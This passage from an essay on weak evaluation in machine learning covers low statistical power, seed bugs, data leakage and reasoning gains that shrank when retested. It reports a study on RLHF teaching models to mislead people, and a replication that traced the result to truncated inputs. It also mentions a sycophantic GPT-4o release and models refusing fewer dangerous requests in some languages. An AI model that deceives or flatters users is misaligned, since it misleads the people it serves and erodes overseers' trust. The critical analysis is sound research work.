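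Li put the study's power at 80% for a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. With five runs per method, the power to detect a difference of that size is about 20% at the 5% level and only 2% or 3% at the corrected level. The study therefore could not show that the variants are no better. For 12 of the 20 methods, all five runs ended with exactly the same loss, so they may not have been independent repeats.

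### Faster tests and more attempts

An engineer can retest a tuned model for far less money than a psychologist needs to repeat an experiment. Li's roughly 240 training runs cost about $705 in total, or about $3 each, and each took about an hour of processor time. Users may also complain, as they did about the sycophantic GPT-4o, and a library's maintainers can correct a default setting for many users at once.

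The engineer's question is also easier than a scientist's, because she has to decide whether to release a model, not whether a theory is true. Gigerenzer points out that Isaac Newton, as master of the Royal Mint, used statistical tests to check the gold in coins but did not use them in his science. If the engineer fixes her error limits and sample size in advance, as Neyman and Pearson recommended, she can apply a test mechanically and still decide well.

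However, when testing takes little effort, an engineer can also easily try again after a failure. Suppose she releases a model only if it wins at least 15 of 20 comparisons with the old one. A model that is no better has a 2% chance of passing. If she tunes ten such models and tests each on new questions, the chance that at least one passes is 19%, and with a hundred models it is 88%. Testing the winner again on new questions would catch most of the models that passed by luck.

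Repeated runs can also be less informative than they look. Li trained with several random seeds to see how much the results varied, but the software never passed the seed to the PyTorch component that shuffles the data, so that component used its default seed of zero every time. One model trained with DPO scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds. After Li fixed the fault, the average was 49.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Li suspects that the same default has misled other researchers.

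A fault can survive in a published study of RLHF even when checking for it would take minutes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that standard RLHF can make models better at convincing people that wrong answers are right. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026).

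Chandna and colleagues found that the software cut the stories so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model's input did not include the story. The language model could therefore learn to sound convincing but had little chance to learn to be right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models gave the same letter about 98% of the time. The original team had not known that its starting model answered "B" in 88.5% of cases, which it could have discovered simply by counting the answers.

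With the full stories, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning first, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the stories cut again and the other changes kept, the model barely did better than guessing. The replication covered only one of the original experiments and had no human judges, and the original study's first author told the replication team that the reward model's limited information was deliberate. Still, the result shows that the missing text mattered a great deal.

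The correction was slow because each run needed eight processors for about three days, and they could do only one at a time. An AI model may now find such faults sooner. According to a post that shares the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Fable 5 found the shortened inputs when asked to look for bugs in the code. People already knew about the fault, so this was not a blind test.

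### Data leakage in machine-learning-based science

The use of machine learning in science is a useful intermediate case between applied statistics and preference tuning. Researchers in many sciences now use ready-made software to train predictive models, and they can test a model in seconds. If quick tests prevented misuse, their papers should contain few serious errors.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had looked for data leakage, in which a model gets information during training that it should not have when it is tested, making its score too high. In 2023 they counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

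Leakage would be easy to cause in preference tuning. Suppose the insurance engineer's file contains five pairs for each customer question, and she sets aside a random tenth of the pairs for testing. Nearly every test question will also appear in the training data, so the test will not measure how well the model handles new questions.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined four papers that claimed complex models could predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. In one, the researchers filled in missing values in the training and test data together. In two others, they misused a dataset whose missing values had been filled in this way, and in the fourth they gave the model variables that stood in for the outcome it was meant to predict. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression. Nobody could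 have found these errors just by reading the papers.

The reviews cover different fields and used different methods, so the total of 648 is not an error rate. One review found leakage in 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers, while another found it in 156 of 171 papers on law. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* (AI Snake Oil) that the total is a vast underestimate.

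Lack of training may explain some of the errors. According to a report in Machine Learning Times, Kapoor said that people sell machine learning as a tool that researchers can learn in a few hours. But Narayanan, a professor of computer science, says he has made several such errors himself.

The survey deliberately leaves out engineering products. An insurer that uses a model to predict claims will eventually see the real claims, but a scientist may never test a published model on new data. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a cancer paper in *Nature* that had more than 600 citations before anyone found the leakage. Preference tuning falls between these cases, because an insurer can count complaints but has no regular measure of whether its assistant's answers were right.

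### Reinforcement-learning gains that shrank

Some researchers who train language models have also reported gains that did not hold up, even though they can repeat a test within hours. After DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, many groups used reinforcement learning, often GRPO, to make small models better at mathematics. A common test was the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

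*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested many of these models under the same conditions, ten times each on the AIME. The table shows average scores for the starting model (a small version of R1) and four models that other groups trained from it.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
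| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |

Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They judged that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly. They also stress that all the gains on the 2024 AIME lie within the range of scores that the starting model got in single runs. That comparison is too strict, because an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. FastCuRL's gain of 7.6 points is more than three times its standard error, so luck between runs is unlikely to explain it. But its gain on the 2025 exam was only 4.7 points, so some of the 2024 gain may not carry over to new questions.

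Reinforcement learning clearly improved models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The best version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 79.4% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, up from 64.3%, but the Qwen developers' own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%.

Underestimating the starting model also exaggerates a gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported lower starting scores than the models' developers or Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured. Prompts, answer limits and the way a program extracts the final answer can all lower a score. Before training, Li's model scored 10.7% when its answers had to follow a required format and 62.9% when the program accepted other formats. Training that taught the model only the required format could raise the first score by about 50 points.

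One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on the 500 problems even when its rewards were random. If the model's true starting score was 64%, but a poor prompt lowered the measured score to 50%, a rise to 71% would be a real gain of only 7 points. Chandak and colleagues compared published scores rather than testing the trained models again, so a better test might have raised the final scores too.

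Such gains have other possible explanations. *Reasoning or Memorization?* points to test questions that models had already seen in earlier training. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO can favour whatever a model already tends to do. When two options were equally good, GRPO moved the model towards the one that was more likely at the start. A model that usually gets an answer right could therefore get it right more often, even though it learned nothing about mathematics from the rewards.

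Quick tests helped people find these errors sooner but did not prevent them. Hochlehnert and colleagues published their results in April 2025, about three months after R1, whereas the bug in the AFNI brain-imaging software lasted 15 years. But specialists did the checking, and they could do it because the claims were public. Nobody outside the insurance company will test its assistant against the model it came from.

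### Why bad methods last

Researchers still disagree about whether misunderstanding caused the errors in statistics. Gigerenzer thinks many researchers sincerely believe in the null ritual. He accepts that careers and funding matter too, but argues that incentives alone cannot explain why experiments have such low power. A researcher who cared only about getting significant results would make each experiment large enough to produce them. He proposes teaching statistical thinking and having editors stop accepting papers that call results "significant" or "not significant".

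Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, showed how bad methods could spread among honest researchers. They simulated 100 laboratories, each with a level of effort $e$ between 1 and 100. More effort reduces false positives but slows the work:

$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1+(1-W)e}, \qquad h = 1 - 0.2\log_{10}e.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance that a false hypothesis gives a positive result, $W$ is the chance that a true one does, and $h$ is the chance that a laboratory starts a study in a given period. Only positive results on new hypotheses are publishable. If $W$ is 0.8 and one hypothesis in ten is true, the formulas give these results.

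| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False-positive rate | Publishable results per period | Share of those that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.63 | 5% | 0.08 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.76 | 20% | 0.20 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 67% | 0.68 | 88% |

A careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as a careful one. In the simulation, laboratories that publish more are more likely to produce new laboratories, which inherit their methods with small random changes. Effort fell steadily, although no laboratory cheated or changed its methods to get ahead. Making half of all studies replications slowed the fall but did not stop it, even though the original laboratory's penalty for a failed replication was 100 times the reward for a publication. The most successful laboratories were careless ones that escaped the penalty by luck.

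Gigerenzer cites Smaldino and McElreath's model when he describes researchers as players in a strategic game, but the simulated laboratories have no strategy. The model also provides an answer to his argument about low power, because a laboratory can run many small studies and publish the ones that happen to succeed. Sincere belief and selection may work together. Smaldino and McElreath suggest that misunderstandings survive when they make positive results easier to get, and die out when they harm careers.

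A simulation can show only that this process is possible. Statistical power to detect small effects averaged 24% across 44 reviews covering 1960 to 2011, with no sign of improvement. Psychologists' samples later grew as recruitment became cheaper and new rewards appeared, which fits an explanation based on costs and rewards better than one based on false beliefs.

In *The Median Researcher Problem* (2024), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that typical researchers, not the best ones, determine which ideas spread in a field, so if most of them do not understand statistics, bad work will spread even though experts see its flaws. He offers little evidence beyond his own impression of how people share research. Some readers replied that lab heads have more influence, and that many ordinary researchers knew about the problems but had no incentive to act. Another argued that engineers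 copy the best work because they can see whether a machine works.

That last objection applies to only part of preference tuning. Anyone can see that an assistant has started to write nonsense, but it is hard to see that it refuses fewer dangerous requests in Korean. Each explanation predicts something different about such hidden faults.

| Main cause | What we would expect in preference tuning | Remedy it favours |
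|---|---|---|
| Sincere false beliefs (Gigerenzer) | Engineers who understand the method release fewer faulty models, even under the same pressure | Teaching |
| Rewards for output (Smaldino and McElreath) | Well-trained engineers also release faulty models where employers reward releases or benchmark scores | Incentives |
| The typical user's standards (Wentworth) | Faulty recipes stay popular after experts expose them, until the tutorials and defaults change | Tools and better defaults |

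The last remedy extends Wentworth's argument. He puts his hope in small, well-informed communities that can do better than a whole field. The maintainers of a library like TRL are one such community, and people who will never read the research use their default settings.

Some evidence supports both incentives and tools. OpenAI's experts released the sycophantic GPT-4o because test users liked it, and a stricter default would have protected the brain researchers who kept their software's threshold. The case for teaching is harder to judge, since even statistics teachers often misread p-values. Gigerenzer would reply that these teachers had learned and taught the ritual, so their results are little evidence of what better teaching could do.
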